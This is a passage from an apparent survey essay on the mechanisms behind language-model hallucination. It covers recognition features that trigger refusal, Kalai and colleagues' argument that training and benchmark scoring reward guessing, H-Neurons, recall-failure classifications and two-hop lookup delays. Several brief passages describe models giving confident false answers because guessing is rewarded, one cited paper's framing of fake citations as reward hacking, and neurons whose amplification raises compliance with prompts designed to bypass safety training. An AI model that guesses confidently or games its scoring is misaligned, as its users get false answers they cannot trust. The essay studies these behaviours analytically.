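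In the reverse question, Paterson is the subject. If training never tied the band to his name, then in the three steps of factual recall, attention has nothing to carry to the last token, even though every component works as usual. The weights contain the fact in one sense, since the right prompt brings it out, but the model can't retrieve it from this question. For the reverse question, the error behaves much like a knowledge gap, and calling it a flow breakdown would suggest a faulty connection where there may never have been one.

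This explanation does not cover every recall failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answers a question correctly only after a stretch of meaningless filler, and Mistral places the Java Trench in the wrong ocean because its instructions have changed. In each case, the question runs in the same direction both times, and the model has shown that it can answer it. Missing knowledge cannot explain these errors, and finding the step that failed requires measurements inside the model.

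## Why a missing fact leads to a false answer instead of an admission of ignorance

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, is given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continues with "Pickleball". When a user asks it in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it has no definitive record of such a person. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report both outputs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model has the same weights and lacks the same fact in both cases, but only the first output is a hallucination.

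A model that lacks a fact, or fails to recall one it has stored, could still abstain, so neither problem is enough on its own to produce a false answer.

Changing the prompt can be enough to make a model abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts an answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained, and reports that an instruction alone reduced hallucinations to zero in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models are old, and the tests had at most 100 questions. An instruction can also make a model say it doesn't know something it can answer correctly. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on model internals, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku says it doesn't know the square root of 27 when told to act as a preschool student, but answers correctly without that instruction.

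### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal sign of whether it can answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions match one recognisable property of the text, and the size of a direction's contribution to the sum indicates how strongly that property is present.

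Ferrando and colleagues collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for attributes such as a player's birthplace. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. For every direction, they then calculated

s = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

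using the vector at the last token of the name. The same score with its sign reversed finds directions for known entities. They picked the directions that worked best on their worst entity type, so a direction that responded only to athletes could not win. The best ones were in the middle layers. One is active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", the other on the made-up "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

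The "unknown" direction could track failed recall as well as missing knowledge. Songs released after the models' training data ends make a cleaner test of missing knowledge. On 283 such titles, the unknown direction was active for 53 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and the known direction for 6, 22 and 13 per cent respectively. Some new songs may share a title with something older, but the unknown direction evidently misses many unfamiliar names, and the known direction is active for a fair number of them in the 9B model. The unknown direction's correlation with the probability of the words in a name never exceeded 0.07, so it doesn't just measure how predictable those words are.

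Ferrando and colleagues then added these directions to the residual stream of the chat versions, which had been trained on when to refuse. Adding the unknown direction raised Gemma 2 2B's refusals from some of 100 questions about unknown entities to almost all of them. Removing that direction from the weights, so that no layer could write to it, greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known direction reduced them only slightly, though it did make the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had otherwise refused. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known direction did not reduce refusals at all. The evidence that an "unknown" signal can trigger refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that a "known" signal can trigger fabrication.

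The interventions were also large, about twice the length of the vectors they changed. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B originally answered Berlin. At a steering strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced an unrelated instruction about baseball.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, but the directions they found also affect refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that chat training reuses a recognition signal the base model already had.

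The same directions also affect the attention heads that carry a subject's attributes to the last token. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these heads extract words such as "Clippers" and "NBA" from the name Kawhi Leonard, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction to a known name reduced this attention, while adding the known direction to an unknown name increased it. To check whether other directions would do the same, Ferrando and colleagues used 100 prompts to compare the average change across heads with the change produced by each of ten random autoencoder directions. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference with the expected sign.

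| Model | Known direction increases attention | Unknown direction reduces attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown direction succeeded in nine comparisons, so the single success probably reflects the choice of direction more than a real exception.

Missing knowledge can thus weaken information flow by triggering a signal that marks a name as unfamiliar. If that signal came on for a name whose facts the model does store, it could cause a real breakdown in flow. But when Ferrando and colleagues turned the signal on for a well-known basketball player, the chat model refused to answer instead of making something up.

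### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its parts. They broke down the model's activity into features, which play the same role as Ferrando and colleagues' directions, and graphed how the features raised or lowered one another's activity on each prompt.

In the chat question about Michael Batkin, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to any chat-formatted prompt activate this group, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activation. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

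If this description is right, turning on the "known answer" features for Batkin should remove the refusal. It did, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to replies such as "Underspecified".

Lindsey and colleagues used the same circuit to explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, it declined. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Turning them on for Batson made the model invent a paper. Suppressing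 them strongly for Karpathy eventually made it refuse. They propose that the familiar name switched off the refusal, even though Haiku lacked the information to answer the question.

The account is based on a handful of prompts, and not every intervention worked. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

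A model can also recognise a name but associate it with a wrong fact. An undated forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the tests to other languages. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the post reports that steering still works on this false answer. Even a recognition signal that worked perfectly would therefore not prevent every hallucination.

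### Whether a misfire is a gap, a flow breakdown or a third cause

If Lindsey and colleagues are right that Haiku stores none of Karpathy's papers, the knowledge gap is the missing title. Judging by its reply, the model also lacked a title for Batson, but in that case it declined to answer. The refusal stayed active for Batson and not for Karpathy, so the failure to refuse is not itself a knowledge gap.

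It is not a flow breakdown either, because the model had no stored title to pass on. The graph shows recognition of the name suppressing the refusal, and doesn't show a signal that the title was missing getting lost. A defender of the flow account could reply that the model needed the information that it had no title, and that this failed to reach the output. But a flow breakdown would then have to include the failure of any internal signal that could have prevented the error, and almost every hallucination would qualify.

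Failure to abstain is better treated as a third cause. It usually acts together with one of the others. A knowledge gap or a recall failure keeps the model from giving the right answer, and the failure to abstain lets it give a wrong one. Such an error can be repaired in two ways. Supplying the title of a Karpathy paper should produce a correct answer, while restoring the refusal produces an admission of ignorance. Because either repair removes the hallucination, the success of one doesn't rule out the other cause.

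It also doesn't show which of the other two causes was responsible. Haiku may well store a paper by Karpathy, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test for this. Suppressing the "known answer" features would lead to a refusal whether or not Haiku stores one.

### Why pre-training leads to guessing

Circuit studies describe how a model ends up answering, but not why training would leave it inclined to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a two-part explanation, with one part for each main stage of training. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

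The first part concerns pre-training, in which a base model learns to imitate a large body of text. It extends an earlier result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". For facts like birthdays, the argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that every statement in the training text is true. Errors in real text should only make matters worse.
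2. Some facts are arbitrary. No pattern in other people's birthdays reveals a stranger's, so a model that never saw the date can only guess.
3. The share of training examples that give the only answer to their question estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared at all. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.
4. Pre-training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text. If the text usually gives a date where a date belongs, and rarely "I don't know", a well-trained base model will do the same, even for people it knows nothing about.

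From these premises, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability the model assigns to the responses it favours and their probability in the training distribution.

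For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20 per cent, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the formula gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so the model must err on at least about 18 per cent of questions. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 per cent because the third term, which is subtracted, grows. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, in the 100-million case, some calibrated model errs on at most about 20 per cent of questions, so the minimum is close to the best a calibrated model can achieve.

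The proof uses facts seen once in training to estimate how many facts the training data lacks altogether. It does not claim that models get facts wrong because they saw them only once, so the birthday example is purely a case of missing knowledge. The general theory also covers other errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word because the model is poorly suited to the task, but it contains no step in which a model stores a fact and fails to recall it. The frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they were asked about, so this minimum can explain few of their errors on those facts.

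Even here, missing facts alone do not make false answers unavoidable. A model that answered "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question would make none of these errors, but its outputs would no longer match the training text, so δ would be large and the minimum error rate would disappear. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, except for base models. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

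### Why later training may not remove it

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, could teach it to abstain. The second part of the argument is that models keep guessing because developers optimise them for benchmark scores that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit but may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fairly good answer that contains false statements.

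To discourage guessing, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would then lose three points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 9) and none by abstaining. The paper recommends this rule for the main benchmarks because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

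The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much benchmark scoring contributes to hallucination in actual models. Measuring that would take an experiment that varies the scoring rule during training and compares the results, which Kalai and colleagues do not report. Developers also try to discourage guessing. For example, Google's report on Gemma 2 describes training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. The two-part theory is consistent with this, since it implies only that such efforts are difficult, but that also makes it hard to test.

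*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, an inability to retrieve the fact and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. It presents its experiment as a complement to their argument, not a correction. The experiment compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to supply the information in both cases, but the honest response differs, so a difference in its behaviour is hard to attribute to knowledge alone.

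Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and treat a biography with one small error the same as a wholly invented one. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search fails, guessing still scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

### Neurons associated with false answers

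If guessing starts in pre-training, base models should already show traces of it. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in individual neurons, the units inside an MLP layer. They studied six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

They drew ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. For every neuron, they measured how large its own output was compared with the output of its whole layer:

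contribution of neuron j = length of neuron j's output / length of the layer's total output

They averaged this over the words that contained the answer, and separately over the remaining words. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the answer words of false responses from everything else, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, called "H-Neurons", made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model.

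On new TriviaQA responses, half of them false, a classifier using these few neurons detected hallucinations with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for one using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Results varied more on questions about invented things, such as a non-existent medicine. Accuracy was 72 to 97 per cent in five models but only 43 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing. In Mistral-7B, accuracy on these questions was 81 per cent with random neurons and 91 per cent with the H-Neurons. An honest response to such a question has to be some form of refusal, so a classifier may do well partly by distinguishing refusals from answers.

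Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), following misleading text in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, and giving harmful information in response to prompts designed to bypass safety training. All four generally rose when the neurons were amplified and fell when they were suppressed. The effect was somewhat stronger in the three smaller models, with an average slope of about 3.0 compared with 2.4 in the larger ones. It was not always steady, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to give in to a doubtful user rose and then fell as the factor increased.

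Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply with a request, even at the expense of accuracy, and that guessing is one form of it. This would help explain why a model that lacks a fact produces an answer anyway, but none of the four tests directly measures whether it does so to comply. Accepting a false premise comes closest, while following a misleading text can be the right behaviour when a user asks for an answer based on that text. The 1,000 questions that a model always got wrong also probably include facts it stores but cannot recall, so the neurons can't be used to tell whether a fact is missing. Gao and colleagues report that turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination without making the model less useful. Separate tests are needed to show whether neurons that predict false answers also cause them.

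To find out when the neurons arise, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base version of each model. The classifiers still distinguished false answers from correct ones better than chance in all six models and on all three question sets, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most of the models, the neurons' weights had changed less during post-training than those of other neurons. Both results suggest that the neurons form in pre-training and change little in post-training.

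This finding fits the first part of Kalai and colleagues' argument but is a weaker test of the second, because benchmark scores cannot have created neurons that existed before post-training. It also fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that base models already have a signal for unfamiliar names. A base model may contain both a tendency to answer and a signal that it lacks the facts, and chat training may then connect that signal to a refusal. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the neurons they studied interact with the recognition signals, and their models did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the default refusal appeared.

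## Which step of factual recall fails

A model that correctly refuses to answer avoids a false answer but still doesn't give the right one. To find out why the right answer never formed, researchers try to locate the step of recall that failed and then repair it, ideally without supplying the answer from outside.

### Two types of recall error

Yu and colleagues took about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", from the ParaRel collection. They kept only relations with one right answer per subject, and gave the prompts to three open models: Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). They counted an error whenever the most probable capitalised token did not begin the right answer.

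They then applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. If the right answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it and then failed to select it (an extraction failure). If it never ranked that high, they concluded that the MLP layers had not retrieved enough information about the subject (an enrichment failure).

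| Model | Prompts answered correctly (%) | Enrichment failures (% of errors) | Extraction failures (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8 | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6 | 67.3 | 32.7 |

The table suggests that Llama-2 and Pythia made most of their errors after the right answer had appeared inside the model, but some of those answers could have appeared by chance. A word passes the test if it ranks in the top 1 per cent of Llama-2's vocabulary, or 320 tokens, in any of the model's 32 layers. If the ranks were random and independent, a word would pass about 28 per cent of the time. Ranks in neighbouring layers are not independent, which lowers that figure, but common answers have an advantage that raises it. "France" could reach the top 320 just because the subject's name looks French.

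Almost all correctly answered prompts pass the test, so it rarely misses a successful retrieval, but this doesn't show how often a word passes when the model lacks the fact. A useful comparison would be how often wrong answers of the same type, such as "Germany" or "Spain", pass for the same subject.

The enrichment label is ambiguous too, since it covers both missing facts and stored facts that the subject fails to trigger. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment failures because it has less general knowledge than newer models. But Pythia, which answered slightly fewer prompts correctly, had less than half GPT-J's share of these failures. The difference may arise because the logit lens works better on one model than the other.

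### Testing the two types by patching

To check whether the components they had identified cause the errors, Yu and colleagues ran the model three times on each prompt and tracked the quantity

y = log (probability of the false answer / probability of the right answer)

1. In the first run, the model receives the ordinary prompt and prefers the false answer, so y is above zero. The researchers save the output of every attention and MLP part.
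2. In the second run, they add random noise to the subject's starting vectors. They keep only the noise that brings y below 1.
3. In the third run, they exchange a single output between the ordinary and the noisy computation and measure how y changes.

The paper's formula puts an output from the ordinary run into the noisy one, but its explanation describes the reverse. In either direction, a large change in y means the component affects the balance between the two answers.

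The lower MLP layers at the subject had the largest effects in enrichment failures, while the upper attention layers at the last token before the answer had the largest effects in extraction failures. The second finding is stronger evidence because Yu and colleagues sorted the errors by MLP outputs alone, which did not guarantee that attention would matter more for one group.

The experiment doesn't show that the repaired component delivers the right answer. Suppose a model gives the false answer "Chicago" a probability of 40 per cent and the correct answer "Honolulu" 10 per cent. Noise that cuts both to 1 per cent lowers y from 1.4 to zero, even though "Honolulu" has become less likely. The cut-off of 1 for y is also too loose. Yu and colleagues describe the noisy runs they kept as preferring the right answer, but the false answer can still be up to 2.7 times as probable when y is just below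 1.

On average, 86 per cent of noise samples failed to make the model prefer the right answer in enrichment failures, compared with 45 per cent in extraction failures. Yu and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the model is only one step from the right answer in an extraction failure. Noise could also work by disrupting a strong association between the subject and the false answer, which would fit the rival view that these errors come from normal recall of a wrong association.

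They also report that models are less certain of their answers in enrichment failures than in extraction failures, but their own figures show the opposite. The average entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens, was 4.54 for enrichment failures and 4.76 for extraction failures.

### Repairs that supply the answer and repairs that do not

Yu and colleagues also tried to fix the errors permanently by further training. Their method raises the probability of the right answer in the MLP outputs and raises it relative to that of the false answer in the attention outputs. They trained each model on questions it had got wrong and tested it on GPT-4's rewordings of those questions.

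After training, the models answered 44 to 50 per cent of the reworded questions correctly, compared with 34 to 46 per cent after ordinary training on the same answers. They still correctly answered 89 to 96 per cent of the questions they had previously got right.

These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence about what originally caused the errors. The training contains the right answers, so it can teach a model a fact it never had. It also applies both corrections to every error instead of repairing enrichment in one group and extraction in the other. The advantage of 4 to 11 percentage points over ordinary training suggests that these components are good places to strengthen a fact, even if they were not faulty before.

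A repair is more informative if the added signal cannot contain the answer. Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found such a repair for questions in languages other than English. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages and used the logit lens to track its predictions across layers. When the model answered correctly, the answer usually appeared first in English, around layer 21 of 28, and the model converted it into the language of the prompt only in the last layers. In 21.7 per cent of the errors, the right English answer formed but the model did not convert it. For example, "Buddhism" might be the top prediction at layer 21 for a Japanese question about Thailand's main religion, but the output would still be wrong.

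The model could translate many of these words when asked directly. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated the average difference between the model's internal vectors for translation prompts and for factual prompts, and added this difference at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. Among cases where the model had the right English answer internally, the share with a correct final answer rose from 40 to 68 per cent. They added the same vector for every fact and every language, so it could not have supplied a particular fact, such as which religion is associated with Thailand.

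Missing knowledge cannot explain the errors that this vector repaired. The information had already reached the last token, and a later conversion failed, so these errors are not flow breakdowns in the stricter sense either.

In the remaining 78 per cent of errors, the right English answer never ranked first, so some of these errors could come from missing facts. Lu and colleagues found that the relation, such as "religion", reached the last token in 33 per cent of prompts in other languages, compared with 43 per cent in English. They derived a second general vector from prompts with worked examples, and it strengthened this step. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. Some of the extra correct answers may be better guesses, because a signal that clarifies the task can also steer the model towards the right type of answer.

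### Facts that arrive too late

Questions that combine two facts are a cleaner test because researchers can first check that the model gives each fact separately. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model must get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 such questions and tested six open models. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". To analyze errors, they selected cases where the model answered both single questions correctly but failed the combined one.

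To see what a vector contained, the researchers used Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a different prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity. John Lennon typically became readable at the token "Imagine" in the early layers. In the middle layers, information about him moved to the last token, where Yoko Ono became readable in later layers. Even when the final answer was wrong, the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) was readable at the first of these positions in 41 to 78 per cent of cases.

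Biran and colleagues propose that the second lookup sometimes starts too late. The early layers can find John Lennon's spouse when his name is in the prompt. But in the combined question, the model identifies Lennon only partway through its layers, and the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his marriage.

They tested this by back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer so that the model could process it again. The table gives the share of errors that at least one such insertion corrected, and the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable.

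| Model | Layer, correct answers | Layer, errors | Errors fixed at end of first step (%) | Errors fixed at last token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41 | 42 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32 | 36 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39 | 47 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63 | 62 |

Back-patching has an advantage over most other repairs because it adds no outside fact. The inserted vector comes from the same model and prompt. But a correction counted if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. The percentages are therefore an upper limit, and reaching it would require knowing the right answer in advance. Some corrections may also be luck, since the model was disturbed many times. Repeating the search with the same number of unrelated vectors would show how many.

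The timing is weaker evidence. The bridge entity appeared three layers later in LLaMA 3 8B's errors than in its correct answers, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in the errors, so late arrival can't explain every error in this group.

### Why a late result is hard to use

Later studies support the idea that depth matters and add that the bridge entity may arrive in a form that the next step cannot use. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) speculates that a model learns to represent John Lennon as an answer to one question but not as the starting point of another, and calls the result an information flow bottleneck.

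Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested a similar idea on a small eight-layer model. They trained it from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The training also included two-step questions, but these left out 2,000 of the facts. The model learned all the individual facts. It could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in two-step training, but stayed near chance if it had not.

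In the failed questions, the lower layers still identified the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had not learned to use an entity to start another lookup. They had learned to handle single facts, for which they only had to output an answer already present by the middle layers. When the bridge entity emerged in layer 5, its vector had almost no similarity to the one the model formed in layer 1 from the entity's name (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the vectors point the same way).

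Zhang and colleagues then built a model that passes its vectors through the same four layers twice, so the same weights have to handle both names in the prompt and entities the model infers along the way. The similarity rose to 0.81. Accuracy on the previously failed questions rose to 97 per cent when only the second fact was new to two-step questions, and to 84 per cent when both facts were. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, accuracy was 79 and 66 per cent, respectively.

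This is strong evidence that a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. However, the evidence comes from a very small model, and the repair changes the architecture and training instead of correcting a single error in an existing model.

*Back Attention* (2025) partly agrees with Biran and colleagues but describes a third difficulty. When information about the bridge entity reaches the last token as late as layer 28 of 32, only the final few layers can use it, though the model stores the relevant facts across layers 20 to 31. This information, the result of the first step, also makes the bridge entity more probable as an output, so it competes with the answer to the second step. A model asked for the spouse may then answer "John Lennon".

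Training also seems able to teach models to carry out steps in order of depth. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models trained on questions with up to four steps used shallower layers for the earlier steps and deeper ones for the later steps. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that the transformer's design makes this order hard to avoid. As the model reads, information moves only from shallower layers to deeper ones, so every result that depends on an earlier one has to form in a deeper layer, and the number of layers is limited. Writing the intermediate result down gets around this limit, because "John Lennon" then re-enters at the first layer as ordinary text.

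Models that answer questions about pictures can have the same problem with a single fact. To name the country of the Perito Moreno Glacier from a photograph, a model has to recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 such models with versions that received the name as text, counting only pictures that the model had identified correctly. Eleven models recalled fewer facts from the pictures than from text. In three LLaVA models, the object's identity became clear only in the middle to late layers, after the early MLP layers that normally retrieve facts.

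Venhoff and colleagues then copied early MLP outputs from the text-only model into these three models, using questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly. This corrected 35 per cent of the errors. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16 per cent, and back-patching corrected 13 per cent. The difference between 35 and 16 per cent supports their account. But the copied outputs come from a separate model and may already contain "Argentina", so a correction doesn't show that the picture model still stores the fact.

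### How far the two-step evidence reaches

Newer, larger models also fail at two-step recall. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test in which models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step ones correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent correctly, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. The questions use facts that the models are supposed to know, so missing knowledge should account for few of the failures. But the test measured only the models' answers, so it cannot show whether an intermediate result came too late, came in the wrong form or was never produced.

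Success rates can also overstate a model's ability to reason through several steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that a model may have seen the first entity and the final answer together in training, or may guess a common answer. In their example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "United States" without working out the year, because texts about the actress often mention the country. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

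Supplying all the facts doesn't necessarily help either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked a question that required using one of those links. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat random guessing.

Together these studies make a good case that flow breakdowns exist, at least when a model has to use one recalled fact to look up another. They do not show how common such breakdowns are in ordinary questions. When a model is asked for Obama's birthplace, his name is already in the prompt, so the early layers can start processing it immediately. Most of the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured in larger models involve single facts of this kind.

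### One prompt with two outcomes

Another way to study single facts is to find prompts that a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false completions. For example, when asked for the capital of Myanmar, it gave the correct answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and Yangon, the largest city, 17 times.

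Akarlar reports that correct and false completions of the same prompt have identical internal states before the first generated token and diverge right after it. The states must be identical at first because the same prompt always produces the same states. The divergence is also unsurprising, because a model that has written a different token is processing a different text.

In a patching experiment on eight of the prompts, with three trials each, Akarlar swapped internal vectors between correct and false completions just after the first token. Inserting a vector from a false completion made a correct one false in up to 87.5 per cent of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse swap corrected a false completion in at most 33.3 per cent of trials, compared with 10.4 per cent when Akarlar sampled the prompt again without patching. Correction worked better when the swap continued over several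 tokens. Akarlar concludes that a false answer is like a basin that the model enters easily but leaves only under sustained intervention.

That baseline suggests a simpler explanation. If new samples on these prompts are correct only about a tenth of the time, almost any disturbance is more likely to produce a false answer than a correct one. Ruling this out would require measuring how often an unrelated vector turns a correct completion false, but the paper's controls test only changes from false to correct.

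The paper also gives different figures in different places for a single swap at layer 20 after the first token: correction rates of 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 per cent, and corruption rates of 87.5 and 58.3 per cent. Correction is always rarer than corruption, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and the use of a single model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters.

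Only four of the 27 prompts were plain factual questions. Most of the others contained a false premise or mentioned something invented, such as "the Krasnov Effect", for which there is no fact to recall. A linear probe on the model's state before the first token predicted how often each prompt would lead to a false answer, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation disappeared within the false-premise and invented-name groups, so the probe seems mainly to have detected the kind of prompt.

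Akarlar argues that the model must have the relevant knowledge because it sometimes answers correctly. That is plausible for Myanmar, although three correct answers in 20 could also come from a weak association. Even if the fact is stored, the model can answer wrongly without any breakdown between the weights and the last token, because it gives both cities some probability and a random draw picks one. It remains unclear why Yangon was so much more probable before the draw, and Akarlar concedes that the method measures only what follows the first choice.

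## False answers produced by normal recall of a wrong association

A model could name Yangon as the capital of Myanmar even when its recall process works as usual. If training texts associate Myanmar more strongly with Yangon, its largest city, than with Naypyidaw, the capital, the steps that normally retrieve a capital may retrieve Yangon.

Cheang and colleagues present the most direct evidence that such errors exist. In their example, the tie between Obama and Chicago that misleads a model about his birthplace also helps it when Chicago is the right answer. (Their own example of a right answer, that Obama "studied in" Chicago, is doubtful, since he taught there but took his degrees elsewhere.)

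### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave them to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 as sentences to complete. Every question asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They chose these relations because each has a single, easily checked answer that a model could not guess from the form of a name. None of the questions asked for a place, so the Obama example is only an illustration.

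To measure how far blocking attention from the subject shifted the output, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q the distribution after blocking, and M the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = sum over all tokens w of P(w) · log₂(P(w) / M(w))

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions share no tokens. Suppose blocking "Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 60 to 10 per cent. If we count all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.21. A drop from 60 to 50 per cent gives 0.007.

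An error counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated as % of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 | 16 |
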